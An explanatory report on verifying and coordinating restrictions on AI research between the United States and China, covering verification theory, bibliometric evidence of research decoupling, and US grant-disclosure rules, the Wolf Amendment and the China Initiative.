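# Whether AI research in the United States and China can be verified or coordinated

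## What it would mean to verify or coordinate research

The United States and China build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each government sees AI as critical to its rivalry with the other. Governments already limit which AI projects scientists in the two countries may share, what they may publish and where they may work. Some researchers want to go much further, with an international agreement to restrict frontier AI research itself. Compliance with either kind of rule is hard to check because research consists largely of people thinking, writing code and running experiments on computers, and outsiders can see very little of that. The value of such rules depends in part on whether anyone can detect violations.

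Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on a July 2026 statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories included senior executives. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories said that the tools for a research slowdown do not yet exist (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a Chinese and Western team, examined how the two countries could turn shared safety goals into claims that each could check. It concluded that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

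### Policing one's own researchers and checking a rival

A government may police researchers in its own country, or it may check whether a rival government is keeping an agreement. These tasks have little in common, but people debating research controls often conflate them.

Within its own borders, a government can use the law to demand records, search offices and prosecute. US "deemed export" rules, for instance, require a US organisation to get a licence before sharing controlled technology with a foreign person, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid inventors to publish or use their inventions. But a government can also issue a rule that nobody can apply. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, including access by its own foreign employees inside the United States. Anthropic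 had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warner (2026), so it shut off both models worldwide.

A state's legal powers end at its border, and it cannot presume that police in another country want to catch violators, because that country's government may secretly back a forbidden project. The most detailed proposal for restricting AI research, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), therefore assigns domestic enforcement and international verification to different bodies. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under their draft, each state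 would create an agency to explain the rules to its own researchers and punish violations. Separately, the United States and China would interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors inside selected organisations.

Each country has reason to care what the other's laboratories do, because a state that makes only its own AI safe may still face the same hazards from other states' systems, and will have weakened its own industry (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States can hold its lead through strong export controls on chips and very strong security around its models. But the lead would have to be long enough to be useful, and Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that an American pause might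 last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

### Four things a rule can restrict

Joint research is work whose authors or funders include institutions in both countries. It is easier to trace than anything else a government might restrict, because scientists want credit and funders want acknowledgement. It is recorded in author lists, institutional addresses and grant records.

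Anyone can spot a paper that violates limits on publication. Compliance is much harder to recognise, because a laboratory that publishes nothing may have stopped the research or may be keeping its results secret.

Personnel rules govern who may work where, and with whom. Employers, universities and border officials keep records that can reveal a breach, such as payrolls, visas and travel histories. These records show where a person is and who pays their salary, but not what they are working on.

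The last thing that could be restricted is research itself, whoever does it and whether or not they publish. The evidence of it is mostly inside the laboratory, in AI chip activity, code, notes and colleagues' memories. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, observes that researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, which often creates a paper trail, though someone would still need access to the laboratory to read it.

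These restrictions can also make each other harder to verify. A ban on publication removes the papers an outsider would use to detect joint work, and a ban on joint work gives two groups a reason to keep collaborating but leave some names off the paper.

### Verification, enforcement and trust

Verification means methods that give one party justified confidence that another is keeping agreed rules. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists three purposes for it: detecting violations, deterring them by making detection likely, and letting a compliant state show that it is complying. None of these requires certainty. In 1988 US Secretary of State George Shultz, defending a treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, told Congress, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," but said the treaty's provisions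 were good enough.

Enforcement is the response to detected cheating, such as sanctions or the other side's withdrawal from the deal. Harack and colleagues treat it as a separate subject but argue that an agreement needs both detection and enforcement. They base this on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of rivals who would each gain by cheating but would both be better off if neither did. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose two rivals each gain 3 a year while both hold back and 1 a year while both race, and a rival who races in secret while the other holds back gains 5 a year. Each values next year's gain at 90% of this year's. Holding back forever is then worth 30. Cheating is worth only 14 if the other side discovers it after one year and races from then on. If the cheating stays hidden for seven years, it is worth about 31, slightly more than holding back. If the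 other side detects the cheating but never responds, it is worth 50.

So detection has to be quick, and it has to lead to a response. The model is probably too optimistic about AI, though, because it assumes that a year's head start is worth the same modest amount whenever it comes. If a short lead in AI could decide the contest, a rival would want far more assurance than it needs in the model.

States have demanded more assurance when the stakes were higher. They agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after solving the problem of verification, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, which Harack and colleagues attribute partly to the great powers' belief that covert violations would not seriously threaten them. An agreement on frontier AI research looks closer to the chemical case, because the United States and China both see AI as strategically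 valuable.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, considers trust between the two countries both unrealistic and unnecessary. Sheehan writes that American officials cannot simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a danger seriously, but that long technical conversations often make clear whether the other side has really thought about the problem. Such conversations provide useful information about a rival's understanding, but they fall short of verification because a government can understand a risk and still take it.

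The hardest claim to verify is that something does not exist. A state can open a known laboratory and give a credible account of what its staff are doing, but it has much more trouble showing that no team elsewhere is doing the forbidden work. Harack and colleagues describe three partial remedies. Inspectors start from what each side declares, search separately for omissions, and keep accounts of any input that exists in finite amounts. The last remedy works for computer chips, which inspectors can count, but not for ideas.

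### Three grades of coordination

The least demanding form of coordination is to exchange information, for example about new threats or ways of testing models for dangerous abilities. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Sharing tests can be risky, because learning how to test for an ability can help somebody build it. Sheehan's rule of thumb is to share what adds much more safety than capability. For example, a country would probably want even an adversary to have a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

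A second level of coordination is for both countries to adopt similar rules in parallel. Each country acts because it thinks the rules serve its own security, whatever the other does. Sheehan recommends combining this with information exchange, under the name "AI safety in parallel", and thinks binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably out of reach for now.

Mutual limits, in which each side accepts a restriction because the other does too, are the most demanding grade. Verification becomes necessary here, because a government that holds back only if its rival does needs to know whether the rival is holding back. Leaders can still announce a limit without any means of checking it. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge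 of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how this would work. Until one of them does, the agreement works much like parallel rules and will last as long as each side finds it in its own interest.

The grades may also be stages. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft agreement describes a path that begins with limited information sharing and domestic tracking of chips and research. The two countries would then open secure channels between officials and notify each other before major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after that. Harack and colleagues' estimates fit this order. They think states can already verify agreements to share knowledge of AI risks, within political limits, but would need several years of serious effort before they could verify rules about the computations inside data centres.

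### Who might break the rules

A method that works well against one kind of violator may be useless against another. Scher (2026) distinguishes three.

The most dangerous case is a covert state project to build superintelligence, like the Manhattan Project. It would have very good security and might have its own hidden data centres. Monitors might not know it exists, so they would first have to find it.

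Established laboratories are a much easier problem. Scher describes these laboratories, which include OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, as very good at developing AI, well known to any monitor and generally law-abiding. Such a laboratory can become a declared organisation, one that the monitors know and that accepts their checks. The remaining task is to make sure that its permitted work does not gradually become forbidden work.

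Scher expects rogue academics and other researchers with little money, some of them perhaps ideologically motivated, to make progress slowly, if at all, or else through a new approach to AI that needs few resources. A handful of people pursuing such an approach on ordinary computers would give a monitor almost nothing to look for. One response is to concentrate on high-risk researchers, people whose skills or current work make them relatively likely to do restricted research.

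### Why some proposals restrict research as well as chips

Three inputs drive most progress in AI: computing power ("compute"), data, and algorithms, the methods developers use to turn the other two into a working model. Compute is the easiest to control because it depends on expensive physical chips from a small number of factories, but controlling chips may not be enough.

Scher and colleagues argue that a fixed cap on training computation would not be enough, because it loosens as algorithms improve. They note that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a training run at the cap would produce a model that had originally needed 81 times as much computation. To prevent this, monitors would have to track ever smaller groups of chips. Progress can also come in jumps,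 as with the transformer, the design behind current language models, which saved about as much computation as two average years of progress. An approach to AI outside today's methods might need far less computing power from the start.

The strength of this argument depends on how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research, which nobody has publicly established. Researchers have to test their ideas on chips, so if good ideas need large experiments, limits on chips will slow algorithmic progress too, and a separate ban on research adds less. If small experiments are enough, chip limits alone will let some of that progress continue.

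Scher and colleagues draft an agreement for the second possibility. It would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents (computing capacity expressed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips). Its Article VIII would also forbid or monitor "restricted research", meaning work that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification, including much more efficient training methods, training spread across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, a broader text on the website of a book that argues for a halt, would restrict any improvement in the methods for creating frontier models and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

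Neither text is any government's policy. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that they are necessary in this one case. They also acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

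## How far American and Chinese AI research has separated

Institutions in the United States and China write more AI papers together than those of any other two countries, and the yearly number rose for most of the past two decades. Both countries' total research output also grew greatly, and joint work did not keep pace. Researchers disagree about whether the two communities are separating, mostly because they measure it differently. The choice of measure matters to anyone who wants to restrict joint research, because a monitor must know what is usual to recognise an unusual change.

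### From counts to ratios

The simplest measure of separation is the number of papers with at least one author at an American institution and one at a Chinese institution. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, cites a database with 64,325 such AI papers from 2010 to 2021, nearly three times as many as the next pair, the United States and the United Kingdom. The number grew about fourfold over those years, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as quoted by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*. From 2020 to 2021 it grew only 2.1%. Joint papers across all fields did worse, falling by 5% in 2021 while international papers in general rose by 7%, according to a Japanese government analysis discussed by ETO, a research-data project at Georgetown University.

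The number of joint papers tends to rise as a field grows, so most analysts report it as a share of some total, and the result depends heavily on which total they use. In an invented example, the United States and China each publish 100 papers in one year, including the same 10 joint papers. Some years later the United States publishes 150 papers and China 600, including 20 joint papers. The joint share has risen from 10% to about 13% of American papers but fallen from 10% to about 3% of Chinese papers.

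| Measure | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Joint papers | 10 | 20 |
| Joint papers as a share of US papers | 10% | 13.3% |
| Joint papers as a share of Chinese papers | 10% | 3.3% |
| Joint papers divided by the geometric average of the two outputs | 0.10 | 0.067 |

Joint work has doubled, and it matters more to the Americans and much less to the Chinese.

Something similar has happened to China's foreign collaborations across all fields. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, found that total Chinese publications rose from about 604,000 in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025, while papers with only Chinese institutions rose from about 464,000 to 1.08 million. The difference, papers with foreign partners, grew by nearly two-thirds, from roughly 140,000 to 230,000, but fell from 23% to 18% of Chinese output. Wagner attributes the falling share mainly to domestic growth and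 warns against reading it as a withdrawal.

Wagner also found that computer science, engineering and physics lost only 3 to 6 percentage points of their international share, while psychology, nursing and other health fields lost 8 to 24. If security policy had driven the decline, sensitive fields should have lost the most. But these figures combine partners of every nationality, so Chinese computer scientists could have replaced American co-authors with Italian or Pakistani ones without changing the figures.

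There is some evidence of such a replacement. In *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) analysed more than 7 million papers on 74 critical technologies, of which AI is only a part. US scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and in slightly more than a quarter by the time of the analysis. ASPI weights each paper by how directly it connects two countries, so a paper by one American and one Chinese author counts for more than one that also has three German authors. To measure the intensity of collaboration, it divides the weighted volume by the geometric average of the two countries' outputs, as in the table's last row. The weighted volume of US-China work peaked in 2019, and its intensity has been drifting back towards its 2005 level. China produced 13% of the research in these fields in 2005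 and now produces nearly 40%.

ASPI attributes at least part of the decline to Western security policies. The timing is consistent with this, but a pandemic and rapid growth in Chinese research occurred in the same years.

### Comparison with a null model

Ratios still don't show how much joint work to expect between two countries. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) illustrates the problem with France, Italy and Tunisia. In 2021 France wrote 198 AI papers with Italy and 52 with Tunisia, but these made up about 5% of Italy's 3,630 international collaborations and almost 15% of Tunisia's 352. France's closer tie is therefore with Italy by count but with Tunisia by share.

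Even 15% might not be remarkable, because France collaborates so much that it would often be a partner if countries chose at random. Gallo and colleagues therefore compare the real network with a null model, a randomised version that shows whether a link is stronger or weaker than expected by chance. Each country is a point in the network, and the weight of a link is the number of papers that two countries share. For each year, they generate 500 random networks that preserve, on average, each country's real numbers of partner countries and collaborations but otherwise leave who works with whom to chance. They use the set of random networks with the greatest entropy among the many that would meet those two conditions, which adds no further assumptions.

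The average weight of a link across the 500 networks is its expected weight, and the standard deviation describes how much it varies between them. The strength of the real link is then

*z* = (observed link weight − expected link weight) / standard deviation

A score of zero means that two countries collaborate as much as chance would predict. Gallo and colleagues call a link significant if its score is above 2. To see how this works, suppose the random networks gave Tunisia and France 20 joint papers on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Their score would be (52 − 20) / 10 = 3.2. If Italy and France had an expected 210 papers and a standard deviation of 40, their score would be (198 − 210) / 40 = −0.3. Italy would have nearly four times as many papers with France, and still a weaker tie than chance predicts. (The expected values and deviations here are invented; the paper counts are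 real.)

Gallo and colleagues applied the method to 1,992,760 AI papers published from 1990 to 2021 and about 1.24 million other papers that cite them. The United States and China have had more joint papers than any other pair of countries since 2008. The number kept rising, but the number expected from their overall collaboration was higher and rose faster. From 2000 to 2021 the two countries' score fell further below expectation, as did their score for citations of each other's work. Two other ways of randomising the networks gave the same result. The separation therefore began well before the US research security measures of 2018, though those measures may have added to it.

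*z* can fall even when the proportional shortfall in papers stays the same. In another invented example, 80 papers where chance predicts 100, with a standard deviation of 10, give a score of −2. If the field grows until there are 800 papers where chance predicts 1,000, with a standard deviation of 40, the score falls to −5, although the shortfall is still one-fifth.

It is also unclear how much of the divergence comes from political rivalry. Gallo and colleagues found that most of the biggest producers of AI research were moving apart, including those within the European Union, which are not geopolitical rivals. Large research systems may simply come to depend less on one another.

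Distance, which the null model ignores, probably also contributes. In *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) modelled 39.35 million papers from all sciences between 2000 and 2022, accounting for the distance between cities and how much each city publishes. American and Chinese researchers worked together about as much as those two factors would predict, so geography may explain part of the shortfall in the null model.

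Wu and colleagues found that geographic distance discouraged international collaboration more over time, with its estimated effect rising from 0.37 in 2000 to 0.48 in 2022. This could explain some of the growing separation between American and Chinese AI research, but not all of it, because the two countries' preference for working with each other has fallen since 2015 even after the model adjusts for distance.

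### Countries tied to both

From 2017 to 2021, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries on several continents. China had 17, mostly with neighbours or old partners such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The tie between the United States and China was not significant.

Gallo and colleagues then examined whether the 30 most productive countries had moved toward or away from the United States and China since 2000. They counted two countries as converging if their scores for both joint papers and citations rose. The United Kingdom and Germany converged with the United States and moved away from China. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan converged with China and moved away from the United States. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel converged with both. These trends don't necessarily reflect current levels of collaboration. India, for example, moved away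 from the United States but still collaborated with it significantly more than chance would predict.

If joint US-China research were limited, ideas could still pass between the two countries through others that work closely with both. A laboratory in Paris, for example, could work with Americans on one project and Chinese researchers on another, and ideas could pass between the projects without any US-China paper.

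The evidence for this group is fragile, though. One of the alternative null models starts from the real network and repeatedly swaps the partners in pairs of links. Under that model, no country converged with both the United States and China. France, the Netherlands and Israel moved towards only one, and Canada, Italy and Japan towards neither. Gallo and colleagues trust their main method more, because the swapping may stop before it has properly shuffled the heaviest links. That is a fair reason, but the existence of bridge countries still depends on the choice of null model, unlike the US-China divergence.

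### Why recent results seem to conflict

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications up to 2025 and divided the period into four phases: a network led by the West until 2009, China's rise from 2010 to 2016, a peak of collaboration from 2017 to 2021, and a "strategic bifurcation" since 2022. These phases are compatible with a divergence that began two decades earlier, because the volume of joint work can peak long after it has started to fall behind the expected level.

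The most optimistic figures come from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main venues for AI research. For WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, a reporter used an AI coding tool to search the author fields of the conference's papers for American and Chinese institutions, and checked as many results as possible by hand. The search found 134 joint papers among 4,497 in 2024 (3.0%) and 141 among 5,290 in 2025 (2.7%). The number of joint papers rose but their share fell, though the fall is small enough to be chance.

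WIRED reasonably calls the share of joint American and Chinese papers fairly constant, but two years at a single conference cannot show a longer trend. A constant share may also hide a growing shortfall. *The AI Science Separation* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025, and when two countries dominate a conference, chance alone would produce many joint papers.

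Li and colleagues examined 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences. They found that the United States and China accounted for about 12.4% of international collaboration from 2020 to 2024, the largest share of any pair of countries. WIRED's 3% is lower partly because it is a share of all papers, not just international ones. If a third of a conference's papers were international and one in eight of those linked the United States and China, about 4% of all its papers would be joint US-China work.

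Collaboration also differs widely between subfields. The US-China pair made up about 15% of international collaboration in web and information retrieval research but only about 8% in machine learning, where Americans worked more often with British and German researchers than with Chinese ones. Machine learning also had the fewest cross-border ties overall, with only 5% of its co-author pairs working in different countries.

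Li and colleagues suspect that tension between the two governments caused the drop in machine learning, but they did not test this. It would be worrying if true, because machine learning supplies the methods behind frontier models. The drop may also be overstated. In the same data, the share of machine learning papers with an industry partner fell sharply, to 11%, even though company laboratories were prominent in the field in those years. Missing information about authors' employers could have lowered both numbers. WIRED's counts show no collapse at NeurIPS, one of the three machine learning conferences in the dataset, although they cover only 2024 and 2025.

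### Reading each other's work

Two groups can stop writing papers together and still learn from each other. Citations offer a rough way to see whether they do.

*One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022) compared American, Chinese and European papers at NeurIPS from 2012 to 2021. Chinese papers made up 34% of the dataset but received only 9% of American citations, while American papers made up 60% and received 34% of Chinese citations. The dataset was small and probably unrepresentative. The study kept 1,792 of 9,460 papers, dropping those with no author information and those from multinational companies. It also dropped papers with authors in more than one region, who are the most likely to cite both sides. Many of the cited works were older than the conference papers and came from years when China published less.

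Wu and colleagues, using far more data, found the same imbalance across all sciences. Chinese researchers have a much stronger tendency to cite American work than the reverse, and American researchers show almost no tendency to cite Chinese work.

Citation comparisons also need a baseline. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026) raises the question of how much Chinese researchers cite compatriots out of preference and how much because there are more Chinese papers to cite.

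Researchers in the two countries have meanwhile come to work on more similar topics. Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* that the lag before Chinese AI research took up American topics had disappeared by 2018. Researchers in the two countries also share tools. Among the NeurIPS 2025 papers, WIRED found 292 with Chinese authors that featured the transformer, which researchers at Google invented, and 106 that used Llama, a family of models from the US company Meta. Another 63 papers with American authors featured Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A ban on joint papers would not end this overlap in topics and tools.

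### Whether joint papers have more impact

Min and colleagues note that papers that American and Chinese researchers write together attract more citations than papers from either country alone. This could mean that collaboration improves research, or that the best researchers are the ones who find partners abroad.

AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024), in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, tried to separate the two explanations. They started with about 5.4 million AI papers published between 2000 and 2021 and assigned each to the country of its last author, who usually heads the laboratory. Joint papers tend to have larger teams, and Chinese-led ones more often come from a leading institution. Either difference could bring extra citations. The researchers therefore compared each joint paper with non-joint papers from the same year, with the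 same team size and last-author institution, and counted citations in the first two years.

Chinese-led papers with American co-authors had more impact than those without throughout the period. American-led papers gained no impact from Chinese co-authors in the first decade, but did in the last five years. The pattern held when AlShebli and colleagues compared papers by the same last author, so better laboratory heads are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The pattern also held when they counted citations over five years.

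Selection can still happen within one laboratory, because a professor may bring in a foreign partner for the most promising project and leave routine work to local students. The matching also did not account for how well known the partner already was or how popular the topic was.

Joint papers may also be cited more because they have two home audiences. AlShebli and colleagues tested this by excluding citations from the lead author's own country, and the advantage remained. But for American-led papers, the test still counts citations from China, where the co-author's colleagues are. Chinese researchers published far more papers in the later years, so those citations might help explain why American-led papers showed an advantage only then.

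Acceptance at top conferences avoids that problem, because reviewers do not see the authors' names. Joint papers were more likely than others to appear at each of the five conferences that AlShebli and colleagues examined. This suggests that joint papers are better on average, though it does not show that collaboration is the reason.

Collaboration with other countries also brings this benefit. Chinese-led papers had even more impact with partners in India, South Korea, Australia, the United Kingdom or Canada than with American ones. For American-led papers, China was the most valuable partner. AlShebli and colleagues suggest that the United States may therefore have more to lose from a separation, but say that this needs further research. The link between collaboration and impact looks solid, but it is unknown how much impact would be lost if a government banned joint work.

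### What publication data miss

The largest studies, by Gallo and colleagues and by AlShebli and colleagues, only cover papers up to 2021, before the release of ChatGPT and the surge of investment in large language models. Those by Zhang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and WIRED cover later years but include fewer papers.

The database that AlShebli and colleagues used omits most papers in Chinese, so it understates China's output. It would also overstate the share of that output that is joint work if researchers tend to write in English when they have American co-authors.

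Affiliations are a poor guide to where people work and whom they know. A single researcher with posts in both countries can make a paper count as international. Someone at Google or Microsoft may work in California or Beijing, and the paper often does not list the location, so Zhao and colleagues left such companies out. They also note that some laboratories at American universities consist largely or entirely of Chinese students, whose papers count as purely American.

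Authors may also change how they describe their work. Wagner compared samples of computer science abstracts from before and after 2018 and found that words such as "malware" and "cryptography" had declined much more in papers from Chinese institutions than elsewhere. If researchers are avoiding sensitive terms, studies that find papers through search terms, as ASPI's does, will miss some of them. The evidence of avoidance is thin, however, and some of the changes may be noise from small samples. "Facial recognition" vanished from the Chinese sample, but the near-synonym "face recognition" declined by about the same amount in China as in the rest of the world.

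The most serious gap in these figures is unpublished research. Wagner notes that publication records omit classified work and projects that researchers avoided for fear of the consequences. They also omit research that companies keep secret, including many of the methods behind frontier models. An American and a Chinese company could begin or end a secret collaboration without changing the figures.

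## Monitoring bans on joint research

A government that restricts joint research has to find out what individual researchers are doing, beyond the field-wide patterns that publication records can show. In the United States, it does this mainly through grants. Federal agencies ask applicants about their foreign ties before funding them, and can later compare the answers with their publications. These checks are part of research security, the rules that protect publicly funded research from foreign interference or unwanted transfer. Agencies designed most of the checks to expose hidden conflicts of interest, and the checks work less well for enforcing a ban.

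### How a funding agency finds out

Monitoring starts with disclosure forms. NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum of January 2021, required research agencies to standardise their questions, and the White House issued common forms in 2024. Senior researchers on a proposal must list their professional posts, including unpaid ones, and all their current and pending research support, whether in money, equipment or staff. They also certify that they do not belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program", a category Congress created in 2022 for certain recruitment schemes, especially those linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Researchers who knowingly give a false answer can lose their grant or be prosecuted.

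The disclosure forms mostly cover jobs and resources, so a professor who co-authors a paper with a researcher in Shanghai, but has no post or funding there, may have nothing to declare.

Universities also certify that they and their staff will follow a grant's conditions, and they must report large foreign gifts and contracts to the Department of Education. But a university learns about its professors' foreign ties largely by asking them, so its certification is not an independent check. The certification mainly gives the university a reason to ask carefully, because it could lose federal money.

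Officials who review a grant proposal can see who would do the work and where, so they can identify planned partners and demand changes before paying. A collaboration that begins in the second year of a grant should appear in a progress report, but the researcher writes that report as well as the proposal.

Of these checks, only comparing the declarations with published papers does not depend on what researchers choose to tell the agency. An official collects a grantee's papers, reads the authors' addresses and the funding acknowledgements, and looks for a Chinese post or grant that is missing from the forms. The National Science Foundation (NSF) does this with commercial publication databases. Outsiders can do much of it too. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party counted more than 1,400 papers over two years that acknowledged Defense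 Department funding and involved Chinese partners. More than half involved organisations tied to China's defence research and industry.

A match of this kind is a lead but doesn't prove a violation. Authors often acknowledge every grant they hold, including some that paid for little of the paper, and the paper may appear years after the work. Many Chinese researchers also share romanised names, so a computer may credit one person with another's job in Beijing. As an invented example, suppose an agency screens 100,000 grantees, of whom 1,000 have an undisclosed Chinese post. If the screening catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, it will produce 800 correct flags and 1,980 false ones. Someone then has to investigate all 2,780, and most of the false flags will probably fall on people with Chinese names.

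### The Wolf Amendment

In 2011, Congress passed a clause, named after Representative Frank Wolf, that bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally with China or any Chinese-owned company" unless a law specifically authorises it. Congress has renewed the clause in later spending laws.

NASA relies heavily on institutions to certify, when they apply for a grant, that they will not work bilaterally with China under the award, even if no money changes hands. NASA counts Chinese universities as covered organisations, but the restriction depends on where people work, not on their nationality, so a Chinese citizen at an American university can work on a NASA grant. Officials have sometimes misapplied the restriction. In 2013 a NASA centre turned away Chinese nationals from a conference on the Kepler space telescope. Wolf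 objected that the law did not require this, and NASA reversed the decision.

The word "bilaterally" makes compliance harder to judge. A NASA-funded paper by one American and one Chinese university looks like a breach, but adding a French university might make the project multilateral and therefore legal. A monitor would need to know whether the French team was a real partner.

Courts have dealt with few alleged breaches. In 2020 prosecutors charged Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, with hiding a post at a Beijing university while holding NASA grants. The jury could not agree, and in 2021 a judge acquitted Hu, finding that prosecutors had not shown any intent to defraud NASA, which had received the research it paid for. Prosecutors also accused Zhengdong Cheng of Texas A&M University of hiding Chinese ties while leading NASA-funded work. He pleaded guilty to reduced charges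 in 2022 and was sentenced to the 13 months he had already served.

### The China Initiative

Both cases belonged to the China Initiative, which the US Department of Justice ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Its stated aim was to counter economic espionage, but prosecutors also used it against academics who had left Chinese jobs or grants off their forms. They usually charged these academics with fraud, false statements or tax offences rather than spying.

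*The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (Guo, Aloe and Hao, MIT Technology Review, 2021) identified 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, about a quarter of whom had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. That share somewhat understates the Justice Department's success, because some defendants were abroad or still awaiting trial. The department won several academic cases that involved hidden funding or false statements. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about a Chinese recruitment programme and concealing income from it. Song Guo Zheng, a medical researcher at Ohio State University, admitted hiding Chinese support while using US grants and was sentenced to 37 months in prison.

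Other cases failed because the forms were unclear or the omission had made no difference. Prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022, after learning that the Department of Energy had not required Chen to declare the Chinese positions in question. Feng Tao of the University of Kansas was convicted on four counts, but a judge threw out three. An appeals court overturned the fourth in 2024 because prosecutors had not shown that Tao's omission could have affected any agency's funding decision. The newer forms should reduce confusion over what to declare, but prosecutors must still prove intent.

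An agency can act on less evidence than a jury needs to convict. From 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, ran its own investigations by writing to universities about scientists suspected of having undisclosed ties. *Pall of suspicion* (Mervis, 2023, in *Science*) reported that 103 of the 246 scientists had lost their jobs. Most of them never faced a criminal charge.

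*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied how the NIH investigations affected scientists' output. It analysed the publications of more than 113,000 US scientists from 2010 to 2021, comparing scientists who had collaborators in China to those who had collaborators in other countries. Once the investigations began, scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive relative to the others, especially when the measure of productivity included the impact of their papers. The decline was steeper in fields that had received more NIH money and collaborated more with China. The investigations explain that pattern better than the pandemic does, although China's closed borders may have contributed in 2020 and 2021.

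This study covers the life sciences, and its results may not carry over to AI. Companies fund much AI research, so a federal investigation threatens a smaller share of the field's funding than in the life sciences. An AI researcher who fears an investigation can also give up federal funding more easily than a biologist can.

That kind of exit weakens the monitoring itself, because scientists who stop applying for federal grants also stop filling in the forms it relies on. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 US-based scientists of Chinese descent. Around 45% of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. Worried scientists were probably more likely to answer, so the true share may be lower.

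### The proposed grants regulation of 2026

On 29 May 2026 the White House proposed to extend a ban on joint work to all agencies that award grants. Section 200.220 of the *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), would bar recipients from using federal money for any "bilateral or multilateral collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" that involved a restricted foreign country or organisation. The ban would also cover travel and indirect costs, the share of a grant that pays for buildings and administration. OMB cites the Wolf Amendment as a precedent, but its proposal differs in several ways.

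| | Wolf Amendment | Proposed section 200.220 |
|---|---|---|
| Money covered | Spending by NASA and the White House science office | Grants and similar awards from all agencies |
| Partners covered | China and Chinese-owned companies | Foreign adversaries and other restricted countries; entities that they control, that are on certain security lists, or that have ties to their armed forces or intelligence services |
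| Form of cooperation | Bilateral | Bilateral or multilateral |
| Exceptions | Specific legal authorisation or, in later versions, advance certification to Congress | Legal authorisation, or a finding by the agency head that the work poses no security risk and serves the national interest |

China's public universities would probably count as state-controlled entities. It is less clear whether a private Chinese AI company would, unless it was on a list or had military ties.

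Under section 200.202(e), research awards would go to organisations established under US law. A foreign organisation could receive one directly only if a statute allowed it or a senior political appointee found a "compelling interest". Agencies would apply a "domestic-first framework", asking for instance whether a foreign partner offered expertise or data that the United States lacked. Foreign organisations could still work as subrecipients or contractors, so this section alone would not end joint research.

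The proposal provides few ways to detect a breach. Under another section, on banned telecommunications equipment, a recipient certifies compliance by accepting a grant. Section 200.220 has no such provision and creates no new disclosure form. Agencies would have to rely on existing forms and on general controls elsewhere in the proposal. For example, recipients would justify each payment request in writing, and agencies could consider public information about an applicant's affiliations and whether it had reported foreign gifts.

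Indirect costs would be especially hard to check. OMB says recipients could still pay for foreign collaborations with non-federal money. But a privately funded project with a Chinese university might share a building, a computer network and an accounts office with federally funded projects, and the recipient would have to show that no federal money had paid for the private project's share of those costs.

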